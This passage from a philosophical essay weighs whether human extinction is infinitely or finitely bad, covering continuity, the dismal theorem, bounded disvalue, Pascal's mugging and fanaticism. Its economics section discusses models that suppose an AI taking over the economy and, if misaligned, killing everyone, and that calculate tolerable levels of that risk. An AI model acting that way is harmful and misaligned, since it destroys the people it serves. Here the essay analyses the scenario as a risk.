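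The other is to treat options as tied when their estimated risks are too close to tell apart, and let finite benefits decide. Jackson and Rogers say something similar about exact ties, where finite consequences count only when the infinite ones balance. Extending this to approximate ties gives the sensible verdict about railways, but it can lead in a circle. Suppose the government cannot distinguish risks that differ by less than 0.5 in a million, and has these options:

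| Option | Risk of extinction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 in a million | 0 |
| B | 1.4 in a million | 1 unit |
| C | 1.8 in a million | 2 units |

A and B count as equally risky, so B's benefit makes it better. For the same reason, C is better than B. But the risks of A and C differ by 0.8 in a million, which is enough to make A better than C. Whichever option the government picks, it regards another as better. Giving extinction a finite disvalue would avoid this, because each small difference in risk would then count slightly against the riskier option, instead of counting for nothing or being decisive.

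### Infinitesimal chances

The least-risk rule also conflicts with continuity, the axiom that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the second. For example, the three outcomes could be survival with a benefit of 1 unit, survival without it, and extinction. A gamble between survival with the benefit and extinction is better than plain survival if the chance of extinction is zero, and infinitely worse if the chance is any ordinary positive number. So no ordinary chance of extinction makes the gamble exactly as good as plain survival.

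Bartha accepts the loss of continuity and keeps the other conditions. He thinks many people's moral views already violate continuity. For example, someone may think that no probability of murder is acceptable in exchange for an ordinary good, and still think a gentle murder less bad than a cruel one.

In his example, a robber stops Alex on the road. If Alex runs, a violent robber will catch him and kill him brutally if the robber is fit, but Alex will escape if the robber is unfit. If Alex cooperates, a violent robber will kill him quickly, fit or not. Giving any murder a value of −∞ makes both choices equally bad. Relative utilities favour running, because it gives Alex a better chance of living. Since people think this way about risks to their own lives, the theory is less strange than it may seem. But Alex is comparing two large risks of death, and his case doesn't show that he would give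 up everything he owned to reduce one of them by a trillionth.

Chen and Rubio keep continuity by letting probabilities be infinitesimal too. In the example, the gamble is exactly as good as plain survival when its probability of extinction is 1/(w + 1), because its expected loss and expected benefit are then both w/(w + 1). Herzberg uses a weaker condition, which requires only that some gamble between the best and the worst outcome be better than the middle one and that another be worse. The probabilities in these gambles may also be infinitesimal.

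So some positive risks of extinction are worth taking for a finite benefit. Chen and Rubio acknowledge a similar limit in Theresa's case, since she could be bribed to switch gods if the gap between her probabilities were a small enough infinitesimal. The philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers holds that any theory with infinite utilities should be able to combine them with infinitesimal probabilities. Hájek's pairs avoid the exception, because even an infinitesimal increase in the first number outweighs any difference in the second, but they violate continuity. The exception hardly matters for choices like Hold and Launch, because one in a million and one in a trillion are ordinary numbers, and it is not clear what evidence could show that a real danger was infinitesimal.

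### Extinction in the long run

The comparison between Hold and Launch assumed that a government can compare the options' probabilities of extinction without setting a time limit. But if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, extinction is certain in the long run under either option. Both options then have an expected loss of w, and the infinite losses cancel. The choice again depends on Launch's benefit and how many centuries humanity can expect to lose by launching, as it would if extinction were only finitely bad.

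The simplest repair is to count only extinction within some period, such as the next century. But the length of the period can change which policy counts as safer. Suppose one energy policy carries a risk of one in a thousand this century and one in 100,000 in each later century, while another carries a risk of one in 10,000 in every century. Over one century, the second policy has a tenth of the risk of the first. Over a hundred centuries, the first has a total risk of about 0.2% and the second about 1%. The total risks are about equal at eleven centuries, and the idea that extinction is infinitely bad gives the government no basis for choosing between a period of ten centuries and one of twelve.

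Hájek discusses a principle by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne that would remove the need to choose a period. When actions produce endless streams of utility, one action is better than another if its running total is always greater from some date onwards. A defender could adapt this to extinction by preferring the option whose total probability of extinction is always lower from some date onwards. The first energy policy is then better, because it is safer from the twelfth century on. Hold is also better than Launch, even if all later risks are the same, because humanity is more likely to have survived to any given date if the government holds.

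This seems the best repair for someone who is sure that extinction will come. But, as Hájek notes of Vallentyne's original, it ranks options without showing how much better one is than another. A government that is unsure which of two policies is safer needs to know how much, so that it can weigh a likely small improvement against an unlikely large one. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) presents a technique that may help. It gives infinite sums their own hyperreal values so that people can compare endless streams of benefits. This bears on the earlier case of a risk that falls from one in two to one in three to one in four, where the expected number of centuries is infinite.

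A defender can also deny that extinction is certain. Suppose the government assigns a 0.1% probability to the hypothesis that humanity will be safe forever if it survives this century, and otherwise expects it to die out eventually. The chance that humanity lasts forever is then 0.000999999 with Hold and 0.000999 with Launch. The gap is only about one in a million, but it becomes infinite when multiplied by w, so Hold ranks higher and no one has to choose a time period. This infinite difference comes entirely from the 0.1% hypothesis. In the other 99.9% of cases, humanity eventually dies out under either option, and the options differ only in finite value.

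## Finite and bounded measures of how bad extinction is

Under the methods for ranking infinite losses, a government must accept any finite loss in exchange for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. Someone who finds this unacceptable can reject premise 1 and say that extinction has a finite disvalue, L, however large. Rendall (2017) takes this view in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. He writes that the loss would be far greater than that of all the disasters in recorded history, but still finite. He says this makes reasoned precaution possible, because it then matters that raising emissions is much more likely to end in catastrophe than cutting them.

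### Continuity

The axiom of continuity, which the least-risk rule violates, gives a formal reason to think the loss is finite. It implies that some gamble between survival with a benefit of 1 unit and extinction is exactly as good as plain survival. If plain survival has a value of zero, there must then be a probability of extinction p, above zero and below 1, for which

(1 − p) × 1 − p × D = 0

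Solving for D gives (1 − p)/p. If p is one in a thousand, extinction has a disvalue of 999, and if p is one in a trillion, just under a trillion. Every ordinary positive p gives a finite D, so accepting both continuity and premise 1 requires allowing infinitesimal probabilities.

A defender of premise 1 can reject the continuity axiom because it implies that some chance of ending humanity would be worth taking for a cup of coffee. Many people would say that this trade is impermissible at any odds, and Bartha's example of murder shows that ordinary moral views often have this form.

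But the axiom doesn't specify how small p is. It could be one in 10^30, far below any risk anyone could detect. Going out for the coffee already carries some remote chance of starting an epidemic that kills everyone, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the trip wrong. Someone who refuses the trade at every ordinary p must also accept unlimited sacrifices for any reduction in risk. Rejecting continuity therefore seems to me harder to accept than keeping it, although the axiom can't settle the matter for someone willing to accept those sacrifices.

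### How much added risk a benefit can justify

Suppose the background risk is q, and an option adds a risk d in return for a certain benefit G. Its expected loss is (q + d)L − G, while the expected loss of the alternative is qL. The option is acceptable only if its expected loss is no larger, which means that

d × L ≤ G

The background risk drops out because qL is now an ordinary number and qL − qL is zero. Launch adds a risk of 0.000999 compared with Hold and brings a benefit of 1 unit, so the verdict depends on L:

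| Disvalue of extinction (L) | d × L | Benefit (G) | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4995 | 1 | Acceptable |
| 2,000 | 1.998 | 1 | Unacceptable |

When extinction is a finite loss L, a benefit G can justify an added extinction risk of at most G/L. If L is a billion, one unit of benefit can justify an added risk of at most one in a billion. A person who thinks extinction is that bad will reject almost everything that defenders of the infinite argument want to reject, but can still approve of a treaty that halves the risk.

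If the government is unsure of L, it should use the probability-weighted average of the possible values. If it thinks 500 and 2,000 are equally likely, the average is 1,250. Multiplying by 0.000999 gives about 1.25, so Launch is unacceptable, even though there is an even chance that L is low enough to allow it. A high estimate of L raises the average more than a low one reduces it, which becomes a problem when the estimates have no upper limit.

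### Finite losses with an infinite average

Suppose that an event causes a loss of 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and in general 2ⁿ units with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probabilities add up to 1, and every possible loss is finite. The expected loss is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

This is the St Petersburg game with losses in place of prizes. If Launch carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of this event and Hold a one-in-a-million chance, both would have infinite expected loss. Swamping would return, and the two options would tie again.

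The same thing happened with the model of humanity's future. Each positive risk per century gave the future a finite value, but spreading one's confidence evenly over all risks from zero to 20% gave an infinite average. So it isn't enough for extinction to be finitely bad whatever the facts turn out to be. Its average disvalue must be finite too, and this isn't guaranteed if the possible disvalues have no upper bound.

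### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument of this kind in economics is about climate change. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem. Nordhaus, who helped found climate economics and became Weitzman's main critic, summarises it as the claim that, under limited conditions, society has an "indefinitely large expected loss" from unlikely disasters, so cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply (Nordhaus 2010).

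The infinity comes from combining two assumptions. One is about utility, the number economists use to measure how well off people are. In the standard formula, the disutility of poverty grows without limit as consumption (what people eat, use and enjoy) falls toward zero. A common version sets utility at −1/c, where c is consumption. If present consumption is 1, utility is now −1, and each halving of consumption doubles the disutility, so utility falls to −2, then −4, and so on. If a disaster had a 1/2ⁿ probability of halving consumption n times, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the expected disutility would be the infinite sum above.

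The other assumption is that the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall too slowly to offset this growth. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) says a distribution has a "fat tail" if those probabilities approach zero more slowly than exponentially. He argues that people who study rare disasters will tend to arrive at such a distribution, because experience of ordinary events teaches them little about extreme ones. They are unsure how widely outcomes are spread, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the probability they assign to extremes.

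His example is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. From 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, he estimated about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for the carbon dioxide and methane that warming itself might release, for instance from thawing permafrost, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates extremely crude and not based on hard science.

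Weitzman's result concerns the value of one more unit of consumption in the future, which is highest when people have almost nothing. With a fat tail, the expected value of that unit is infinite for any utility function in which risk aversion, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, stays above some positive level. Taken literally, the result implies that people today should give up almost anything to guarantee people in the future one more unit.

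In this model, the people with infinite disutility are those who survive with almost nothing. Extinction enters the model only through the measures economists take to remove the infinity. The theorem therefore supports premise 1 only weakly, even if its assumptions are true.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's cap

As Rendall recounts, Nordhaus thought that a catastrophe on this scale would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably severe damage, and improbable complacency among scientists and governments as the warning signs accumulated. He also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad outcomes. A government might find it rational to fight preventive wars to head off barely visible shifts of power in the distant future.

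Nordhaus also objected to how Weitzman combined the 22 studies. Weitzman had averaged their distributions, as if each came from a different model that might be right. Nordhaus preferred to treat the studies as repeated observations from one model, which makes extreme values less likely. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that most climate scientists would regard them as different models. Weitzman said that even if Nordhaus was right, and the chance of warming above 6.4°C was 2% instead of 5%, he would still find it disturbing.

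Weitzman's reply about the utility function is stronger. Nordhaus had complained that the function can produce extreme results, but Weitzman pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of function in all his own modelling. If the results for extreme cases depend on which function an economist chooses, that dependence also undermines the moderate results from Nordhaus's model. Weitzman noted that the usual formula for climate damage was a guess fitted to small amounts of warming. Economists then extended it to large amounts, mainly because it was familiar.

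Weitzman later compared the disagreement to advice about fire insurance. One adviser says full cover is unnecessary because so few houses burn down, and another says it is essential. Even if they are equally credible, tossing a coin between them would be foolish. In Rendall's numerical version, the first adviser is 60% likely to be right and puts the yearly chance of fire at one in 10,000, while the second puts it at one in 1,000. The cover costs 200 dollars a year and is worth 500,000 dollars if the house burns down. On the first adviser's figure it is worth 50 dollars a year, so a homeowner who followed the more credible adviser would decline it. Weighting each figure by the chance that its adviser is right gives a 0.00046 chance of fire, which makes the cover worth 230 dollars a year, more than it costs.

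This is a good argument for giving weight to pessimistic models, but it doesn't depend on the loss being infinite. The calculation works only because the house has a price. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant only that the loss could be large enough for small probabilities to dominate a decision, not that it was literally infinite.

Weitzman's own remedy was to cap the loss. Economists calculate the "value of a statistical life" from the money people accept for small risks of dying, as Mishan proposed. Weitzman's cap is a similar figure for the end of civilisation or of the natural world as we know it. He expected it to be very large and conceded that the results would depend critically on it.

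How much they depend on it varies with the shape of the tail. Suppose again that a disaster halves consumption n times and that the loss is 2ⁿ units, up to a cap. The table gives the expected loss for two invented distributions, one in which the probability of n halvings is 1/2ⁿ and a fat-tailed one in which it is about 0.61/n².

| Probability of n halvings | Expected loss with a cap of 1,024 | Expected loss with a cap of 1,048,576 |
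|---|---|---|
| 1/2ⁿ | 11 | 21 |
| About 0.61/n² | About 78 | About 34,700 |

Raising the cap about a thousandfold adds only 10 units to the expected loss in the first row but multiplies it by more than 400 in the second. If Weitzman is right about fat tails, a government can't ignore how bad the worst outcome is just because it is unlikely. His theorem shows that the expected loss depends on L, but it doesn't provide a value for it.

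### Bounded disvalue

Instead of capping the losses in one model, someone could hold that there is one finite limit that no outcome's disvalue can exceed. No expected loss can then be infinite, since an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A simple function of this kind gives n deaths a disvalue of

1 − e^(−n/k)

where k is a constant that sets how quickly the function approaches its limit of 1. Suppose k is one billion. A thousand deaths then score almost exactly one-millionth, and for numbers this small, twice as many deaths are twice as bad. For larger numbers this proportion breaks down:

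| Deaths | Disvalue |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.632 |
| 4 billion | 0.982 |
| 8 billion | 0.9997 |

The first four billion deaths add 0.982 to the disvalue, and the next four billion add only 0.018. By this measure, the certain death of four billion people is worse than a 98% chance that all eight billion die and a 2% chance that nobody does. The gamble's expected disvalue is 0.98 × 0.9997, or about 0.980, although its expected toll is 7.84 billion deaths.

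On this measure, Parfit's two wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone, differ by less than 0.00003. One could add a separate term for the loss of the future, but that term would also need a limit to keep the total bounded. Losing a sufficiently long future would then count for about as much as losing one a thousand times longer.

The bounded function also permits more risk than counting every death equally. Suppose Launch's benefit is saving people who would otherwise die. If every death counts equally, an added risk of 0.000999 to eight billion people is worth taking only if Launch saves at least about eight million lives. With the bounded function, saving about one million is enough, because the deaths of eight billion people count as only about a thousand times as bad as the deaths of one million.

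Increasing k postpones the problem. If k is 100 billion, eight billion deaths are almost twice as bad as four billion, which seems right. But anyone who also counts people who would have lived in the future will soon reach numbers much larger than k. A loss of one trillion lives would score 0.99995, so even a far larger loss could score only slightly higher. The idea of a bound doesn't determine the value of k, and the choice of k can reverse a verdict.

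### Tolerable risks in two economic models

Economists have recently used functions with a different kind of limit to ask how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) assumed that AI could raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, but might kill everyone. He gave death a utility of zero, so the loss from extinction is the value of the lives humanity would otherwise have had. He also discounted the future, giving less weight to later benefits, which keeps that value finite.

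Jones's results depend mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has an upper limit. He chose the other constants to fit a typical American figure for the value of a year of life, about 250,000 dollars, or six times yearly consumption.

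In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life is currently worth six times annual consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and using AI for another year is worthwhile. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, this happens after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total extinction risk is about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society should never start, because the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%.

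Jones then considered a one-time risk from adopting AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, even if AI makes consumption infinite.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little value when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today, so it is 6 now and can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth would raise it much of the way from 6 to 7 anyway. The normal future is worth about 93% of the one with infinite consumption, so an extinction risk above about 7% isn't worth taking for infinite consumption.

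Extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does, and halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower figures. They assume that AI takes over the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and that with some probability it is misaligned (its goals conflict with human welfare) and kills everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the largest acceptable risk is about 0.28%. It is about one in 87,000 with a coefficient of 2, and 45% with a coefficient of 1.

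At a coefficient of 2, Jones would accept a risk thousands of times larger. The main reason seems to be the starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and give life at that minimum a utility of zero. Their published figures fit their formulas if people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, perhaps because they measured yearly consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar. Utility is then so close to its ceiling that more consumption would add almost nothing. In their preferred case, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six.

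Replacing that starting level with one that matches Jones's six, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk in their preferred case from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure therefore depends on an unusually high value of life. This doesn't show that 16% is acceptable, since Jones's figure comes from the small risks that individuals take with their own lives. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse.

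Growiec and Prettner also calculated what people would pay to remove the danger. With a coefficient of 1, people would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This figure also depends on the starting level. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on making AI safe. This conclusion is more secure than their exact percentages because they report that current spending is close to zero as a share of world output.

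Both models imply premise 1 if the future isn't discounted. As Jones's effective discount rate approaches zero, the value of the ordinary future grows without limit, while infinite consumption still adds only a finite amount of utility to each year of life. The largest acceptable risk therefore falls to zero. If AI also lowers the death rate, the acceptable risk can instead be large. In one of his examples, the effective rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Because the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much, a risk of up to about 91% would be worth taking, even with a coefficient of 3.

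### Limits on gains and limits on losses

The functions in the two models limit how good a year of life can be, whereas 1 − e^(−n/k) limits how bad any number of deaths can be. These limits have opposite effects on the threshold d × L ≤ G. A limit on gains rules out large added risks of extinction whatever the benefit, which is probably as close as a finite theory can come to Schell's conclusion. For example, if no benefit can be worth more than 100 units and L is 2,000, nothing can justify an added risk above 100/2,000, or 5%. A limit on losses keeps L down, so smaller benefits can justify a given risk.

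Economists can easily confuse the two because the standard utility function has a limit on one side only. With a coefficient of 2, utility has a ceiling but no floor. Weitzman got an infinite expected loss from this kind of function by considering consumption close to zero, while Jones got moderate figures by considering consumption that only grows. In Jones's version, 7 − 1/c is negative whenever consumption is below a seventh of its present level, so a life that poor counts as worse than death. At a thousandth of present consumption, a year has a utility of −993. A long future at that level would count as much worse than extinction, so anyone who applied the function to such cases would have to recommend extinction to avoid extreme poverty.

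A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complained that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because people who don't care much about enormously wonderful or terrible futures won't give up much to reach or avoid them. This is a fair criticism of using such a model to persuade someone who thinks the value of gains has no limit. The assumed limit still needs a defence, and evidence about how people value a second car or a bigger house may not show how good the best possible human future would be.

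The ceiling also applies only to one person's utility in one year. The total still grows with the number of people and years, so someone who doesn't discount the future can again face an infinite gain or loss. Only a limit on the total rules this out, but it makes anyone who adopts it indifferent between very large losses.

### A ban as a rule for fallible people

A finite L implies that some risks of extinction are worth taking, but people might still do best by refusing to take them. Utilitarians have long made a similar point about lying. Someone who decides whether to lie by estimating the consequences each time will often err in their own favour, and may do more good by following a rule against lying.

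Rendall applies this idea to Jonas's imperative of responsibility, the principle that nobody may gamble with the existence of mankind. He thinks that cost-benefit analysis would itself justify the principle if it gave full weight to harms that could permanently impoverish the future, though most readers see the two as rivals. Since it is neither practical nor necessary to work out every case, he would rule out such gambles so that nobody takes them lightly. Jonas himself called the priority of bad prophecies over good ones a "pragmatic rule".

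An invented example shows how a rule could do better than case-by-case estimates. Suppose L is one million units, and officials regularly consider projects that each bring 500 units of benefit with an estimated extinction risk of one in 10,000. The expected loss is 100 units, so each project seems to gain 400. But if one estimate in twenty is too low by a factor of a hundred, those projects have an expected loss of 10,000 units, for a net loss of 9,500. The average result is then 0.95 × 400 − 0.05 × 9,500, a loss of 95 units per project, so the officials would do better to reject every project.

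Officials who knew how often they were wrong could reach the same answer by calculation, since the average risk is 0.000595 and the expected loss is 595 units. The rule helps officials who don't know their error rate, or who want the benefit too much to correct for it. An official who underestimates the risk of flooding will eventually see a flood and can learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Schell's advice to treat the possibility of extinction like its certainty is easier to defend as a rule of this kind than as a result of multiplying by infinity.

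To be useful, the rule must cover only some risks, since almost any act could conceivably end in disaster. Rendall restricts it to a small number of threats, such as climate change and nuclear war. He explains that climate change has a well-understood mechanism, and that there is good evidence that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. For most other acts, there is no more reason to think that acting is the riskier choice than to think that abstaining is.

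Rendall admits that some cases lie in between. Adapting an example from Elster, he imagines that television broadcasts might attract visitors from space, who could destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. The two chances are very unlikely to be exactly equal. He thinks it is less absurd than it sounds to ask whether a slightly higher chance of destruction should decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*. He notes that before the first atomic bomb test, it was reasonable for the physicist Arthur Compton to consider the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even if it was only about three in a million.

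But the government can consider a risk without banning the act that creates it. If it banned every act that seemed even slightly more likely than not to raise the risk of extinction, it would again be following the least-risk rule, which demands unlimited sacrifices. If L is finite, the government has a reason to ban fewer acts. It can ban the gambles where mistakes are common and serious, and permit broadcasts because the difference in risk, multiplied by L, is smaller than their benefit. To do this, it needs at least a rough idea of L.

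Rendall also expects new technology to add to the list of banned gambles, making the rule more and more restrictive. He answers that extreme caution would be the only reasonable response to a world full of such dangers, and that the fault might then lie with technological development rather than the rule.

The rule doesn't determine a choice when every option is on the list, as with deterrence and disarmament. The government would still have to estimate the two risks and multiply the difference by L.

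## Tiny probabilities of enormous finite losses

If L is finite, a government can weigh extinction against other things, but if L is large enough, everything else matters little by comparison. Suppose extinction would prevent 10^52 lives because humanity would otherwise spread far beyond the Earth. Suppose also that each life counts as one unit and that Launch would save one life.

Because L is finite, the probabilities now matter. Hold has an expected loss of 10^46 lives and Launch has an expected loss of 10^49, so Hold is clearly better. As with any finite L, the background risk doesn't affect the comparison. But the largest added risk that a benefit G can justify is G/L, which is now extremely small. The table compares this limit with the limit when L is eight billion, which counts only the people now alive.

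| Benefit | Largest added risk if L is 8 billion | Largest added risk if L is 10^52 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving one life | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 10^52 |
| Saving a million lives | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10^46 |
| Saving everyone now alive | Any risk | About 1 in 10^42 |

Nobody could show that a new vaccine had less than a one-in-10^46 chance of ending humanity. Withholding the vaccine carries some risk too, so in practice the government must follow the least-risk rule again, and the million lives that the vaccine would save directly hardly affect its choice. Guard costs a billion units and lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which is now worth 10^40 lives, so the government must still choose it. There is a limit to what the government must sacrifice, but everything humanity has is worth less than that limit.

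Doubting the figure of 10^52 doesn't help much. A government that gives it a probability of only one in 10^20, and otherwise counts eight billion lives, still gets an average of about 10^32 lives lost in an extinction.

These verdicts rest on fanaticism, which Jeffrey Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) states for losses as well as gains. Whether extinction is a large enough loss for fanaticism to apply depends on L. But someone who rejects fanaticism can resist the argument even if L is enormous.

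### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against fanaticism is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars. He says that our world is a computer simulation and that, if he doesn't get the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with more than seven trillion layers.

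The stranger is almost certainly lying. But for the threat to be negligible, the chance that he isn't would have to be as tiny as the number is large, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should be. On one formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can describe a gigantic number, so the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI reasoning this way would let such threats override everything else. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

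*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal sensibly replies that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks for the probability that he will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. When he wonders whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite.

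Pascal's mistake may be committing to one probability before he hears the offer. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who sets the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so that no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day of bliss. The mugger replies with a larger scheme involving many other muggers, and Pascal has to make his probabilities fall faster. Each change works mathematically, but the mugger complains that Pascal's only reason for it is that he doesn't want to pay.

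The extinction argument, like the mugger's, makes up for a low probability with a large stake. But evidence about asteroids and wars supports the probability of extinction, while the mugger offers only his word. Also, nobody raises the stake of extinction after hearing the probability, as the mugger does. If L is 10^52, a one in 10^60 chance of extinction is too small to outweigh a single life. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs a life, so a defender of premise 1 is in Pascal's position even though nobody has raised the stake.

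### Two thousand small steps

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing to let tiny chances decide has problems of its own. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then one that gives a hundred years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

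Beckstead and Thomas note that the paradox also applies to losses. Suppose a disaster will certainly kill a million people. A 99% chance of ten million deaths seems worse. A 98.01% chance of a hundred million deaths seems worse still. Each step cuts the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the deaths by ten.

| Steps | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 million |
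| 1 | 99% | 10 million |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 million |
| 100 | About 37% | 10^106 |
| 2,000 | About two in a billion | 10^2006 |

If every step makes things worse, the last gamble must be worse than the first, so the government should let a million people die to avoid a two-in-a-billion chance of the larger disaster.

The case is less clear for a loss of the size assumed here. Going from a million deaths to 10^52 in tenfold steps takes only 46 steps, and if each step lowers the probability by 1%, it is still about 63% at the end. Lowering it to two in a billion takes about 2,000 steps, so each step could raise the stake by only about 5%. A 5% larger loss with a 1% lower probability is worse in expectation, but not obviously worse overall. The paradox is most convincing for losses far greater than any extinction could cause.

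Beckstead and Thomas see three ways out, all with unwelcome implications. The first is to accept the whole series, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A reckless government would let a million people die to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough finite loss, and the same holds for any other positive probability. An infinite loss is worse than that finite one, so the government would also let a million people die to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss. This brings back the infinite argument. If a reckless government gives any positive probability to extinction being infinitely bad, it must make the sacrifices it hoped to avoid by choosing a finite L.

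A government can instead stop somewhere in the series, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. At some point, it holds that no increase in the loss can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Bounded disvalue leads to this result, since a loss close to the limit can hardly get worse. Beckstead and Thomas object that a timid person's choices then depend on distant events. Suppose the choice is between creating some lives with a tiny probability and creating a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The larger project seems obviously better. But suppose it would succeed only if another galaxy, which the choice cannot affect, is already full of good lives. On a timid theory, the project's extra lives may then add too little to matter. A timid government would therefore have to know about lives in other galaxies before it could judge how bad human extinction would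 be.

Another of their arguments uses a raffle. A ticket has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An improved machine saves 10,000 when activated, but fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. The next one saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each machine seems better than the one before. The thousandth improved machine saves an astronomical number of people, but nobody if it fails, so the ticket's chance of saving anyone is 9.9%. On a timid theory, the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 people can be at least as good as this 9.9% chance.

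The remaining way out is to deny that "worse than" is transitive, so that A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. A government could then agree that every step makes things worse and still prefer the last gamble to the first. But whichever option it chose, it would regard another as better, as in the earlier example of risks too close to tell apart. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, although they think it fair for readers to take that option more seriously after seeing the alternatives.

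### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it, though most philosophers treat it as a sign that a theory has gone wrong. In his main example, a donor can either give 2,000 dollars to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund speculative physics with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson thinks the physics is the better choice, and his arguments don't assume that people should maximise expected value.

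He first discounts the intuition against it, arguing that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

One of his arguments starts from the principle that multiplying all the stakes by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. If they wouldn't also rather save one person for certain than take that chance, their preference changes when the stakes are a thousand times larger, which violates the principle. If they would always choose the certain benefit, however small, then there must be two probabilities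 between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no benefit at the lower probability, not even saving everyone, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

His most original argument involves the Indus Valley civilisation, a large Bronze Age society about which historians know little. A donor who cares about the total value of the world does not know how good life was there. Wilkinson shows that, for some kinds of uncertainty, adding this unknown value to both gambles makes the risky one better by a very weak principle called stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

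The donor could spend years studying the Indus Valley until no uncertainty remained. Anyone who rejects fanaticism would then judge the risky gamble no better than the safe one, whatever the research had found. So they know in advance that they will reach this judgment, but must judge the risky gamble better until they have done the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

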